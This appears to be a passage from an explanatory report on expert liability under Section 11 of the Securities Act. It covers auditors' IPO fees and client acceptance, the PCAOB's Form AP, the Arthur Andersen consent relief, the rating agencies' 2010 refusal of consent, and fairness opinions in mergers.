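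Venkataraman and colleagues judged audit quality by accruals, the difference between a company's profit and its operating cash flow. A sale on credit, for example, adds to profit before the customer pays. Managers can inflate profit by recording sales early or setting aside too little for bad debts, and both raise accruals. A company about to sell shares has a motive to do this, but the researchers found that audited accruals before the IPO were negative, and lower than those afterwards. They saw little support for the view that auditors give in to clients who want to inflate the offering price.

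Auditors also earned more for IPO engagements than for later ones. Some of the difference pays for the extra work an IPO requires. But a substantial portion of the fee was associated with a proxy for the auditor's exposure to liability under the 1933 Act, and this held for both the level of fees and the change in them.

These results are what one would expect if liability made auditors more careful and more expensive, but they don't prove that it did, because an IPO changes much more than the auditor's liability. Underwriters and their lawyers also review the accounts. The existing owners have usually promised not to sell their shares for about six months, so they may prefer to report flattering numbers later, when they can sell. Fees are also hard to interpret, because a bigger offering exposes the auditor to bigger damages but also tends to come from a bigger company, which takes longer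 to audit.

Managers may also be keeping the accounts honest because they fear lawsuits themselves. Billings and Lewis-Western (2016) note that earlier research credits this fear with restraining most managers, and they ask whether it is justified. In 2,037 IPOs, they found that companies with inflated earnings were more likely to face litigation if investors had relied on those earnings when pricing the shares. Most Section 11 plaintiffs don't have to prove reliance, so it probably matters because of its effect on losses. If investors had already discounted the suspicious profits, the shares had less far to fall when the truth came out, and investors had smaller losses to sue over.

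*The Quality of Financial Reporting Around Initial Public Offerings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) summarizes research that compares IPO companies that later restated their accounts with those that did not. The restating companies had paid higher audit fees and a larger share of the proceeds to their underwriters. Their discretionary accruals, the part of accruals that ordinary business doesn't explain, were unusually high before anyone had announced an error.

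Auditors and underwriters seem to have had some idea which companies were risky, and charged them more. But the auditors still gave these companies the opinions they needed, on accounts that turned out to be wrong. The higher fees may have paid for extra hours of work that didn't catch the errors, or they may have compensated the auditors for the risk of a lawsuit, which would have done nothing to make the accounts more accurate.

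### Damages that auditors rarely pay

Auditors charge for this risk even though they hardly ever pay settlements. In *IPO Gatekeeper Liability*, Strauss (2025) studied more than 3,800 IPOs from 1997 to 2019 and found that settlements paid by auditors and underwriters were "exceedingly rare", even when there were signs that they had checked the company poorly. She calls their liability under the Securities Act "largely theoretical."

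Part of the reason investors seldom use Section 11 is probably that the threat of liability works, since Strauss also finds that bankruptcies and restatements are uncommon among newly public companies. But this doesn't explain why auditors so rarely paid when there were signs of inadequate checking. Strauss suggests that gatekeepers worry about their reputations, and that their lawyers treat the liability as real whether or not anyone collects. Douglas and Bates made much the same point in 1933, observing that businesses act on what they fear courts will do.

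An auditor can also reasonably charge for a risk that seldom materializes. The rare payments can be enormous, and even a successful defence is expensive and can take years, as PwC's did in the Bloom Energy case. Money that reaches investors and money spent on the dispute itself can have opposite effects on an auditor's willingness to take a client.

### How more liability can increase the supply of audits

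The accounting profession has long argued that heavy liability makes auditors reject risky companies, which then struggle to raise capital. Laux and Newman (2009), in *Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions*, point out that this argument leaves out the fee, since in practice a client can offer to pay more. The earlier break-even example held the expert's fee fixed and showed how much risk it would cover. Laux and Newman use a formal model to work out when a client will offer a higher fee.

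In the model, an entrepreneur needs outside investors to fund a project and an auditor to attract them. The auditor spends money looking into the entrepreneur and then accepts or rejects the engagement. If it accepts, it chooses how thoroughly to audit. Investors decide what terms to offer, knowing they may be able to recover something from the auditor if the audit fails.

Laux and Newman divide liability into three parts: the chance that the auditor will be sued and found liable after a failure, the damages it pays to investors, and its other costs, such as lawyers' fees, penalties and lost reputation. They call the third part litigation frictions.

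Damages go round in a circle. The auditor expects to pay them, so it asks for a higher fee. Investors expect to receive them, so they give the entrepreneur better terms. The entrepreneur uses the savings to pay the auditor's higher fee. Laux and Newman call this the triangle effect. In simplified form, if the audit work costs *c*, the overall chance of a successful claim is *q*, damages are *D* and frictions are *F*, then

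fee = *c* + *q*(*D* + *F*)

net cost to the entrepreneur = fee − *qD* = *c* + *qF*

The damages cancel out, but the frictions remain because nobody on the investors' side receives them. Suppose the work costs $1 million, the chance of a successful claim is 0.5 percent, damages would be $40 million and frictions would be $10 million. The first row below uses these invented figures, and each of the other rows changes one of them.

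| | Auditor's fee | Extra that investors pay for the shares | Net cost to the entrepreneur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1.25 million | $0.20 million | $1.05 million |
| Damages double | $1.45 million | $0.40 million | $1.05 million |
| Frictions double | $1.30 million | $0.20 million | $1.10 million |
| Chance of a successful claim doubles | $1.50 million | $0.40 million | $1.10 million |

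Higher damages also lead the auditor to do a better audit. Better information improves decisions about whether to invest, which makes the project worth more to the entrepreneur. Because he would lose the project if the auditor refused, he raises the fee by more than the increase in expected damages. If the fee rose only by that increase, higher damages would not affect which clients auditors accept. With more to gain from the engagement, the auditor looks into the client more carefully, so on these assumptions higher damages make auditors reject *fewer* good clients by mistake.

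Frictions have the opposite effect on rejections. They make the engagement less attractive, so the auditor puts less effort into evaluating clients and rejects more good ones. The entrepreneur can offer a higher fee, but in this case he recovers none of the increase from investors. Like damages, frictions raise fees and audit quality.

A stricter legal regime makes a successful claim more likely, which raises both expected damages and expected frictions. More liability therefore reduces the supply of audits when the added frictions outweigh the gain from better auditing. Laux and Newman show that auditors reject the fewest good clients under a moderate regime and more under a very weak or very strong one. On this account, a ruling like *Hunt*, which weakens the regime, could make an auditor either easier or harder to find.

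The triangle depends on investors expecting to be paid. If Strauss is right that auditors almost never contribute to settlements, investors have little reason to offer better terms, and auditors mostly fear friction, meaning years of litigation and the embarrassment of being a defendant. This friction is the part of liability that makes auditors reject sound clients. It would also explain why audits are careful and fees are high even though auditors rarely pay, since friction raises quality and fees without any money reaching investors.

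In practice, investors don't keep all the damages an auditor pays, because their lawyers take a share, and so do insurers. The simple formula also treats a 0.5 percent chance of losing $40 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $200,000. That is tolerable for a firm with billions in revenue, but not for one that $40 million would bankrupt. The smaller firm would want more than $200,000 to take that chance if it planned to pay its debts in full, but would accept less if it were happy to go bankrupt. Investors would be unwise to pay extra for a claim against a firm that would choose bankruptcy.

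### Which clients auditors take

Auditors usually turn down work in private, but there is a public record when they part with an existing client. A listed company that changes auditors must report the change to the SEC on Form 8-K and mention any recent disagreement with the old auditor. *Pricing of Risky Initial Audit Engagements* uses these filings to identify risky clients and compares the fees their new auditors charged.

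The Big 4 (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) charged 45 percent more in the first year if the new client had reported a disagreement or a similar problem. The premium lasted at least three years. Smaller firms charged no premium. Big 4 firms had also been raising their fees for troubled clients as the problems developed, before those clients changed auditors.

This fits the earlier prediction that liability matters most to well-capitalized firms. It could also be that the Big 4 do more work for troublesome clients, or that smaller firms have to compete harder for clients of any kind. Most of these were also ordinary annual audits, so the premium reflects the general risk of lawsuits and scandal more than Section 11 in particular.

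Charging a troubled company more can also have much the same effect as refusing it. If Big 4 firms quoted troubled companies 45 percent above the usual fee and smaller firms quoted the usual fee, some of those companies would choose the smaller firms without any Big 4 partner having rejected them. The risky clients would then end up with the auditors least able to pay investors. May worried about this outcome in 1933, but the fee figures don't show how often it happens.

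A firm that stops auditing listed companies altogether escapes several burdens at once, so liability may not be why it leaves. Since 2002, anyone who audits a listed company has had to register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audits and disciplines auditors. The work also takes specialized staff, who are expensive to recruit and keep. Auditors' liability under Section 11 has barely changed since 1934, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for a sudden wave of departures. A better sign of its effect would be a firm that kept auditing companies already listed but refused to take new ones through an IPO, although that firm might only be avoiding the longer hours.

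### The lead partner's name

The PCAOB's attempt to identify the partner in charge of each audit is a smaller test of what auditors object to. Investors knew which firm had signed an audit report but usually couldn't tell which partner had led the work, and the PCAOB's inspectors had found that quality varied a good deal within firms. In 2009 the Board suggested having the lead partner sign the report personally. According to the PCAOB's *Disclosure of Engagement Partner and Certain Other Participants*, the Board dropped the signature in its 2011 proposal but still wanted the partner named in the report, which it proposed again in 2013.

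The audit report goes into the registration statement, so a partner named in it might have to file a personal consent and might become a defendant alongside the firm. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents the profession, objected to both the liability and the practical difficulty of collecting consents. For example, a company that reused an old report in a new offering might have to track down a partner who had since retired.

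Some supporters of the rule replied that naming a partner would not change the grounds on which anyone could be liable, and that the Board was giving the issue too much weight. The Board nevertheless moved the name in 2015 to a separate filing, Form AP, which goes into a searchable public database. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016), the PCAOB calls the move "primarily a response" to concerns about liability and consents. The partner's name would appear neither in the registration statement nor in any document incorporated into it, so the Board thought that Form AP should not trigger the consent requirement or raise concerns about Section 11.

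Investors generally preferred to see the partner's name in the audit report but considered the form an acceptable second best. The Board let firms name the partner in the report as well, although almost all the accounting firms that commented had asked it to prohibit this or at least not encourage it. Board members called the form a compromise, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB approves audit transparency rule*. They approved it unanimously in December 2015.

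The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still objected, arguing that the PCAOB should not require disclosure unless it could do so in a "liability neutral" way. The Board declined to promise that. The SEC found in its *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rules* (2016) that the Board had taken reasonable steps to address the liability concerns. Firms have had to disclose the partner's name for audit reports issued since 31 January 2017.

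Investors gave up very little information. For a registration statement, the form is due within ten days of the first filing that contains the audit report. The PCAOB chose that deadline so that the name would be public before the company began pitching its shares to investors. Investors did give up a possible claim against the partner personally, but the firm remained liable as before. Most accounting firms that commented on the point agreed that the form dealt with some or all of their concerns about liability, so they evidently objected more to the partner's consent than to the publicity. Whether partners would have refused to sign is unknown, because the PCAOB gave way before any of them had to decide.

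### Offerings without Arthur Andersen's consent

In March 2002 a much larger problem with consents arose when federal prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms, over the destruction of documents about its client Enron. Andersen had audited many listed companies, and they could not wait for the outcome of the case. Within days the SEC issued emergency rules, which its *Requirements for Arthur Andersen LLP Auditing Clients* describes as a way to keep information flowing to investors and limit the disruption. The law firm Holland & Knight (2002) told clients that a company could temporarily file unaudited accounts if it filed accounts audited by another firm within 60 days and explained any material differences.

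The rules also dealt with registration statements, in which a company selling shares normally has to include several years of audited accounts, with each auditor's consent to the use of its report. A company that replaced Andersen in the spring of 2002 and wanted to sell shares in 2003 could get its new auditor's consent for 2002. But Andersen had audited the accounts for 2000 and 2001, and by 2003 it had stopped auditing public companies and lost most of its staff. The company could pay for a new audit of those years, which would be slow and expensive, or call off the offering.

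Rule 437a, set out in the SEC's *Written consents* (2002), also let a company leave out Andersen's consent if it had not already obtained that consent, had made reasonable efforts to get it, and clearly disclosed any resulting limits on what investors could recover. The rule has not been repealed.

Buyers lost their Section 11 claim against the auditor for the years Andersen had audited, because Andersen had not consented to being named. If the 2001 accounts turned out to be false, buyers could still sue the company, its directors and the underwriters under Section 11. They could also sue the new auditor under Section 11 if the error had carried over into the 2002 accounts. They could still sue Andersen for fraud, but only by proving intent or recklessness.

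The lost claim may not have been worth much, since Andersen had few prospects and many other people were suing it. The main obstacle to its consent was the firm's collapse rather than fear of liability, and the SEC decided that companies should not be shut out of the market because of it. The rule did require companies to warn buyers about the lost claim, and buyers who read the warning could pay a little less for the shares. That would be Laux and Newman's triangle in reverse, with the issuing company bearing the cost.

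## Credit rating agencies: the refusal of July 2010

In July 2010, credit rating agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings in registration statements because consent would have made them liable as experts. SEC staff then let issuers sell securities without that consent, much as the SEC had done for Arthur Andersen's former clients after the firm collapsed in 2002. Andersen had barely been in a position to consent, whereas the rating agencies were solvent, busy and able to do so. Their refusal is probably the clearest case of experts withdrawing because of Section 11, and it stopped a whole market for a day or two. However, the agencies kept rating bonds and refused only to have the ratings quoted in registration statements, which largely determines how much the case can show about the effect of liability.

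### Rule 436(g) and its repeal

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, given as a grade from AAA down to D, for default. The borrower usually pays for the rating. The SEC formally recognizes some rating agencies, and S&P, Moody's and Fitch are by far the largest of these.

From 1982, the SEC's Rule 436(g) exempted SEC-recognized rating agencies from expert liability. An issuer could quote their ratings in a registration statement without their consent, and investors had no Section 11 claim against the agency, because the ratings did not count as prepared or certified by an expert. Agencies without SEC recognition did count as experts, but they did very little business. *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB* (2011), a letter from Massachusetts Attorney General Martha Coakley to the SEC's chairman, gives much of this history.

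The exemption became hard to defend after the financial crisis of 2008, in which mortgage bonds with top ratings defaulted in huge numbers. In October 2009 the SEC asked for comments on ending it. Five of the eleven letters it published came from employees or consultants of the four major agencies (the fourth is DBRS), and all five opposed the change. Michel Madelain, the chief operating officer of Moody's, predicted that agencies would cover fewer borrowers and that credit would shrink, especially for smaller borrowers. Laurence Tribe and Thomas Goldstein, lawyers advising Moody's, saw a substantial risk that agencies could not prepare ratings at all if they had to prove their own care in court. Three groups that spoke for large investors who used the ratings, including CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, supported ending the exemption.

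Congress settled the question before the SEC did. Section 939G of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, provided that Rule 436(g) "shall have no force or effect." A December 2010 note by Morgan Lewis describes the provision as four lines on the last page of a lengthy part of the Act. Few people noticed it in a law of 2,300 pages, but Congress seems to have understood what it meant. Republican congressman Kevin McCarthy tried to delete it because it increased liability, but he lost the vote. The Act's findings call rating agencies gatekeepers and recommend holding them to the same standards of liability as auditors, securities analysts and investment bankers.

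The repeal came at a bad time for the agencies, because two recent rulings had gone against their traditional defense that ratings are opinions, which the First Amendment protects as it protects a newspaper editorial. According to Morgan Lewis, a federal judge in New York refused in September 2009 to apply that defense to ratings that agencies had given to a select group of investors, and a California judge took a similar view in May 2010 in CalPERS's lawsuit against Moody's and others.

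Section 939G did not oblige any agency to consent to anything. Like the appraiser with the warehouses, an agency could still refuse.

### From 15 to 26 July

Moody's, S&P, DBRS and Fitch all responded to the new law by saying that issuers could not use their ratings in registration statements. Moody's announced its response on 15 July, S&P's president, Deven Sharma, sent out a letter the next day, and DBRS published its comments on 20 July. Fitch's refusal was already known when it issued its full statement on 23 July. Fitch argued that ratings rest on predictions that "by their nature cannot be verified as facts", and said that it would withhold consent until it fully understood the liability. It would go on publishing ratings and research in the meantime.

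The refusal mattered most for asset-backed securities. Ford Motor Credit, the car maker's lending arm, can sell a pool of its car loans to a trust. The trust pays for the loans by selling bonds, which it repays from the car buyers' instalments. Some classes of bond are repaid first, and others absorb the early losses. Few investors want to examine thousands of car loans, so these sales normally depend on the bonds getting a particular rating.

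If the sale of any class of bond depends on a rating, an SEC rule called Regulation AB requires the issuer to disclose this in the prospectus, the part of the registration statement that goes to buyers, and to name the agency and the minimum grade. After the repeal, including this information without the agency's consent broke another rule, so an issuer could comply with both only if the agency consented.

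On Tuesday 20 July, Sharma met Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chairman, to discuss the change and other matters, a source told the Wall Street Journal (Shrivastava and Johnson, 2010, *SEC Breaks Impasse With Rating Firms*). President Obama signed the Act on Wednesday. Ford Motor Credit reportedly pulled a $1.08 billion bond sale the same day, as did another issuer (Asset Securitization Report, 2010, *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*).

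The repeal took effect on 22 July, and public sales of asset-backed securities stopped. Ford Motor Credit wrote to the SEC that day, asking to omit the ratings for a limited time. SEC staff replied the same evening with a no-action letter, promising not to recommend enforcement against issuers that omitted them. Although Ford had asked only about its own offerings, the letter covered every issuer of asset-backed securities, for offerings that began before 24 January 2011. The law firm Seward & Kissel quotes the stated purpose as "to facilitate a transition for asset-backed issuers."

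Ford was selling its bonds again by Monday 26 July. Moody's and Fitch were rating them, according to American Banker's *Ford Motor Credit in $1B Bond Sale*, and Fitch had published a report on the deal for investors. The bonds were rated as they would have been a month earlier, but the prospectus did not mention the ratings.

News reports made the halt sound enormous by citing the size of the whole market, which far exceeded the sales lost that week. Marketplace's *Unintended consequences financial overhaul rule stifles bond market* (2010) described a $1.4 trillion market as essentially shut down, while American Banker put the market at $700 billion. Shrivastava and Johnson mention "several offerings", but Asset Securitization Report counts only Ford's and the unnamed issuer's. Financial Sense's *Rating Agencies Hold SEC Hostage* quotes Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve,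 as saying only that the problem "does inhibit somewhat" the sale of these bonds.

A longer halt would have been serious. Ford Motor Credit's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2010), shows that securitization entities owed $43.2 billion of its $88.5 billion of debt at the end of September. Some of that debt came from private sales, to which Section 11 does not apply, and issuers shut out of the public market could have sold more bonds privately. The trade association SIFMA warned that they would have to, and that regulators and investors would see less of the market's activity. A halt of a day or two was probably too short to push many deals into the private market.

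### Why corporate bonds carried on

The agencies refused consent for ordinary corporate bonds as well, and hardly anyone was inconvenienced. Companies had no duty to put a rating in the prospectus for a corporate bond, so they could leave it out. SEC staff also explained within days where a company could still mention its rating. Hamilton (2010), in *SEC Responds Quickly to Concerns Over Dodd-Frank Nullification of Securities Act Rule*, summarizes their answers, which come to roughly this:

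| Where a company mentions its rating | Does it need the agency's consent? |
|---|---|
| In the registration statement or formal prospectus, to recommend the bonds | Yes |
| In the same documents, to explain its borrowing costs, its access to cash or a contract that refers to the rating | No |
| In a "free writing prospectus", a sales document outside the registration statement | No |
| In a term sheet or press release that meets the SEC's conditions | No |

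A bond salesman could therefore give an investor a term sheet that showed the rating and a prospectus that left it out. The investor got the same information and lost only the chance to sue the agency under Section 11. In the week when asset-backed sales stopped, companies sold seven new junk bonds (bonds with low ratings) worth $4.8 billion, up from four worth $2.1 billion the week before, according to Shrivastava and Johnson. This is only a rough check, since companies often sell junk bonds privately.

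In both markets, the same agencies faced the same new liability and refused. The asset-backed securities market halted because, in addition to that refusal, a disclosure rule required the rating to appear in the one document where it created liability.

### The letter that did not expire

The relief was supposed to last six months. On 23 November 2010, SEC staff replaced the first letter with a second, *Regulation AB Item 1120* (2010), which extended the relief "pending further notice." They wrote that the agencies were still unwilling to consent, and that without an extension nobody could make a registered offering of asset-backed securities. They also wanted time to finish the other rules that Dodd-Frank required. According to Asset Securitization Report's *SEC extends no action letter on 436(G) repeal*, Tom Deutsch, who ran the American Securitization Forum, an industry body, said that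 the entire public market would otherwise have closed in late January.

In a no-action letter, SEC staff tell issuers what they intend to do, but the letter doesn't change the law or bind the Commission, and investors can still sue. Coakley complained in March 2011 that large companies were telling shareholders the SEC had "permitted" them to omit ratings, when the staff had only promised not to pursue the companies. She thought issuers might still be liable to investors for leaving out a fact that the rules required.

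The letter has nevertheless survived several attempts to have it withdrawn. In January 2022, ten organizations and individuals asked the SEC to withdraw it, in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit* (2022). The Consumer Federation of America and others petitioned for the same a year later. In June 2023, SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw suggested in the SEC's *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M* that the agency could review whether the letter "strikes the right balance".

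It appears to be still in force in late 2026. The SEC's published copy has no note of withdrawal, and Jaubert still treats it as current in a law-review post written after the used-car lender Tricolor went bankrupt in September 2025. Some of Tricolor's bonds had AAA ratings, and their price fell to 12 cents on the dollar. Section 11 would have helped the buyers only if Tricolor had registered the bonds with the SEC, and Jaubert does not say whether it had.

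### Lost supply or a successful boycott

One reading of these events is that liability ended the supply of an expert opinion. The agencies had warned the SEC seven months earlier, Congress went ahead with the repeal, and the market stopped on the day it took effect. Pat Milano, an executive vice president at S&P, said that greater legal risk would force the firm to change whom it rated (Treasury & Risk, *Raters strike before ink is dry*, 2010).

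Coakley thought the boycott worked because the SEC yielded. In her view, the SEC could have given the market time to price the new liability, or made it easier for new agencies to gain recognition and recognized some that were willing to consent. It could also have tried to write a formal exemption, although she thought that legally risky. She had little sympathy for the argument that the exposure was too uncertain to price, remarking that "calculating risk of loss is the business of the rating agencies." Americans for Financial Reform similarly argue that the staff letter defeated the clear intent of Congress.

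The supply of ratings did not fall, which is an obvious problem for the first reading. Rating executives told Treasury & Risk that they intended to keep rating every issue they were asked to rate, and that investors could easily look the ratings up. Ratings that investors could sue over under Section 11 disappeared. That is a real loss to investors, but a different one from having no opinion at all.

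An auditor who refuses consent loses the client. But from the evening of 22 July, when the SEC let issuers leave ratings out of the prospectus, a rating agency could refuse consent and still sell the rating at the same fee, so it had nothing to gain by consenting. The agencies' continued refusal in November is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done if refusing had lost them the business.

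But the boycott reading also goes too far in places. Americans for Financial Reform write that section 939G "required" each agency to consent, which it did not. The separate announcements do not prove that the agencies had agreed on anything, since each had its own good reason to refuse and had opposed the change in 2009. If the SEC had waited, an agency that consented while the others refused would have had the public asset-backed market to itself and could have charged more, but it is unknown whether any agency would have consented.

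The price of accepting liability might not have been prohibitive. Suppose bonds like Ford's lost a tenth of their value, or about $108 million, and the agency had a 0.5 percent chance of having to pay all of it. (The loss rate and the probability are invented.) The expected cost would be $541,000, or 0.05 percent of the money Ford was raising. Ford would have paid that, if reluctantly. If Laux and Newman's argument about auditors also applies to rating agencies, investors would have offset part of the cost by giving Ford better terms.

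The agencies have a better argument than this suggests, because their mistakes tend to come all at once. An agency that overestimates house prices makes the same mistake in every mortgage bond it rates, whereas an auditor who misses a fraud has usually missed it at only one company. According to Americans for Financial Reform, 30 to 35 percent of the mortgage bonds initially rated AAA over a ten-year period had defaulted by the end of 2017. If an agency owed $108 million on each of a hundred deals in the same year, it would owe nearly $11 billion, and a slightly higher fee on each deal would not cover that. A sensible firm might refuse that risk even for a fee that looks generous for any one bond.

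It is unclear how much liability the agencies would have faced. Fitch argued that nobody can verify a rating as a fact. That would be a decent defence under *Omnicare*, which the Supreme Court decided five years later, but a weaker one for an agency that had ignored its own data or skipped its usual checks. Coakley also quoted a leading treatise on securities law, in which Louis Loss and Joel Seligman wrote that Section 11 had once terrified the whole financial industry and then produced no substantial recovery for thirty years.

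It is also unclear how hard the agencies had to push. Harrington (2023), a researcher and longtime critic of the agencies, told the SEC that one of its commissioners, Michael Piwowar, had described the letter's origins at a conference in December 2015. By this account, SEC staff decided that section 939G should not take effect and asked Ford to send the request. Piwowar joined the Commission only in 2013, so he was not describing his own decision, and the story rests on Harrington's word. Ford's spokeswoman said at the time that the company had worked with the SEC to find an approach, which is consistent with Harrington's account but also with an ordinary consultation. If the account is right, the SEC gave way before the market had stopped for a full day.

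### Australia, where the regulator held firm

A similar dispute in Australia a few months earlier ended differently. Exemptions had allowed issuers there to quote the three big agencies' ratings without consent. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) proposed ending these exemptions in *Consent to quote credit ratings in disclosure documents and PDSs* (2009), and announced in November 2009 that it would. From 1 January 2010, an issuer needed the agency's consent to quote a rating and to the form and context in which it appeared. ASIC said this would make the agencies accountable for ratings in disclosure documents and give them more control over how issuers used the ratings.

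At the same time, agencies had to choose between two licences. A wholesale licence let an agency serve only professional investors. To serve the general public, it needed a retail licence and had to join an outside dispute-resolution scheme. ASIC presented the scheme as a quick, cheap alternative to court for claims of up to A$150,000, rising to A$280,000 in 2012.

S&P withdrew its application for a retail licence that November and applied for a wholesale one. It said the scheme would interfere with the independence of its analysis, RNZ (2009) reported. Moody's reportedly did the same (Banking Day, *S&P takes a stand*). Rogers (2010) noted in *Retail opportunity for Australia Ratings* that by July 2010 none of the three big agencies had sought a retail licence.

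The agencies chose a licence under which their consent would have been no use. ASIC's *Disclosure of credit ratings in Australia* states that an issuer may not put a rating in a retail prospectus if the agency has only a wholesale licence. The common description of the agencies as withholding consent is therefore right in effect but slightly inaccurate in law. The amounts at stake in each claim were tiny by the standards of Section 11, so the agencies seem to have objected mainly to letting an outside body judge complaints about their ratings.

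ASIC did not back down, and ordinary investors lost ratings as a result. Banking Day's *Ratings agencies start to make their absence felt* reports that Fitch not only kept its ratings out of prospectuses but also withdrew its A- ratings on two securities aimed at retail investors, one from Macquarie and one from Suncorp-Metway. This is better evidence that liability reduces the supply of opinions than anything that happened in the United States that July. But the agencies kept their wholesale business, so they gave up a part of the market that they could apparently do without.

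A competitor also appeared, as Coakley later hoped one would in the United States. In July 2010, about eight months after the big agencies withdrew, Australia Ratings, a small firm that former S&P employees had set up, obtained a licence to publish ratings for retail investors. One small firm could hardly rate everything the big agencies had covered. If the American regulator had waited for willing newcomers, the market would probably have stayed closed for much longer than a day.

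### Ratings after Dodd-Frank

The agencies avoided Section 11 liability by refusing consent, but Dodd-Frank also exposed them to liability that did not depend on consent. Section 933 made it easier to bring a fraud claim under Rule 10b-5. An investor can now start a case by alleging facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. The Act also gave the SEC more power to penalize agencies for inaccurate ratings. Lawrence White, an economist at New York University who favoured more liability, conceded to Treasury & Risk that agencies with too little protection would become unduly cautious and less useful.

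Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, tested that possibility on American corporate bonds. They reasoned that the new penalties were lopsided, because an agency can expect a lawsuit if it gives a high rating to a company that then fails, but not if it gives a low rating to a company that survives. The agency can protect itself by doing better research or by simply lowering all its ratings. If it lowers them all, investors should learn to take less notice of its downgrades.

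Dimitrov and colleagues compared 18,606 rating announcements from January 2006 to July 2010 with 8,019 from July 2010 to May 2012, excluding financial companies. They controlled for each company's debts, profits, size and similar characteristics. The odds that a bond had a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after Dodd-Frank as before, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 54 percent. The odds of a "false warning", a junk rating on a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

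Investors also reacted less to downgrades. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02 percent around a downgrade before the Act and 0.65 percent after it. The fall in share prices, measured against the market, shrank from 2.46 to 1.25 percent, though this change is statistically weaker. The reaction of bond prices to upgrades did not change. The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch had little business and Moody's and S&P had the most to lose. In those industries, the odds of a junk rating more than doubled, and the odds of a false warning were about eight times as high.

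These results are fairly persuasive evidence that agencies became more cautious, but less so about whether they became more accurate. The economy was recovering, and in the raw figures average ratings rose from BB+ to BBB- while the share of false warnings fell from 45 to 39 percent. The finding that agencies became harsher depends on the model correctly predicting how much further ratings should have risen. The researchers did check for effects of the business cycle, and found no similar shift around the 2001 recession in the industries where Fitch was weak. False warnings are also an odd measure, because most junk bonds survive any given year and almost any increase in junk ratings will therefore produce more of them. Because no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, the study cannot show whether agencies got better at avoiding the mistake that had worried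 Congress.

Other research on the period is mixed. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings cut borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies, apparently for fear of a further downgrade. But *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that S&P's ratings of US state governments became higher and more stable after the Act, with fewer downgrades. States very rarely default, so an agency risks little by rating them generously.

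None of this research measures the effect of section 939G. States do not register their bonds with the SEC, and Dimitrov and colleagues say that the agencies' refusal made the section less relevant to their findings. They also left out asset-backed securities because too much else had changed in that market since 2008. Their figures do indicate how agencies responded to liability that they could avoid only by giving up ratings altogether. The agencies kept rating corporate bonds, with about 340 rating announcements a month in the sample before the Act and about 360 a month after it. If the study is right, they also graded more harshly.

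## Fairness opinions in mergers: banks consent and limit what they say

In 2010 a rating agency could refuse consent and still sell its rating, but an investment bank advising on a merger is less free to refuse. If the buyer pays in new shares, the bank's opinion normally goes into a registration statement, and most of the bank's fee is often due only if the merger closes. Banks routinely consent in these mergers but limit what the opinion covers and who may rely on it.

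### What the board is buying

A fairness opinion is a letter, usually a few pages long, in which a bank tells a company's board that the price in a merger is fair, "from a financial point of view", to a stated group such as the company's shareholders. The bank values the company using the share prices of similar companies, the prices paid in similar mergers, and the cash that management expects the business to produce. Each method gives a range, often a wide one. A bank that thinks the shares are worth between $18 and $27 can call an offer of either $20 or $26 fair.

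Houlihan Capital, which provides fairness opinions, explains in *Fairness Opinions* (2018) that they do not recommend how shareholders should vote and do not cover the tax consequences, the relative merits of the deal or the effect of pending lawsuits.

No law requires a board to get a fairness opinion, and boards mostly want them for protection. Marshall Stevens' *Fairness Opinion Advisory Service Sheet* (2025), another provider's sales document, says the firm's advice can "help insulate directors and officers from legal challenges and liability." Demand grew after Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) that Trans Union's directors had approved the company's sale without informing themselves properly and could be personally liable. The court said a fairness opinion was not essential, but directors elsewhere concluded that getting one was safer. Delaware law also lets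 directors rely in good faith on an expert's advice.

The target's board often requests a fairness opinion from the bank that is already advising it on the sale. The bank is commonly paid one fee for delivering the opinion, whatever it concludes, and another if the merger closes. If those fees were, say, $2 million and $18 million, a bank that called the price unfair would probably lose the $18 million. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers, therefore requires a bank that has reason to know that public shareholders will see its opinion to disclose in it whether the bank is also advising on the deal and whether its pay depends on completion. Berger, Geoffroy and colleagues (2023) explain in *How Do Multiple Regulators Regulate?* that FINRA regulates the banks that supply information about conflicts of interest, while the SEC oversees the companies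 that publish it.

*Do Fairness Opinion Valuations Contain Useful Information?*, a study of mergers between 1998 and 2005, found that buyers' advisers were more optimistic about the target's value than targets' advisers were. This is the expected pattern, because a high valuation makes the price look reasonable to the buyer and a low one makes it look generous to the seller. It doesn't prove that the banks skewed their figures, since a bidder has probably found advisers who think well of the target.

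### Paying in shares or in cash

Newly issued shares are securities, so a buyer that pays with them usually has to file a registration statement. In November 2008 SEC staff published two answers about the fairness opinions in these documents, and PwC reprints both in its online accounting library. Answer 233.01 requires the company to file the bank's consent to the inclusion or summary of its opinion. Answer 141.01 requires the bank's consent to being named.

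If the buyer pays cash, it has no new shares to register, so the bank has no liability under Section 11 for its fairness opinion, even if the letter and the price are the same as in a stock deal. The target normally sends its shareholders a proxy statement with the information they need to vote on the merger.

In a share merger, the bank can't easily stay unnamed. An issuer can often present an appraiser's figure as its own, but a board that wants credit for consulting a bank has to tell shareholders it did. SEC rules then require a summary of the opinion, and Delaware's courts expect shareholders voting on a merger to get a fair summary of the bank's analysis.

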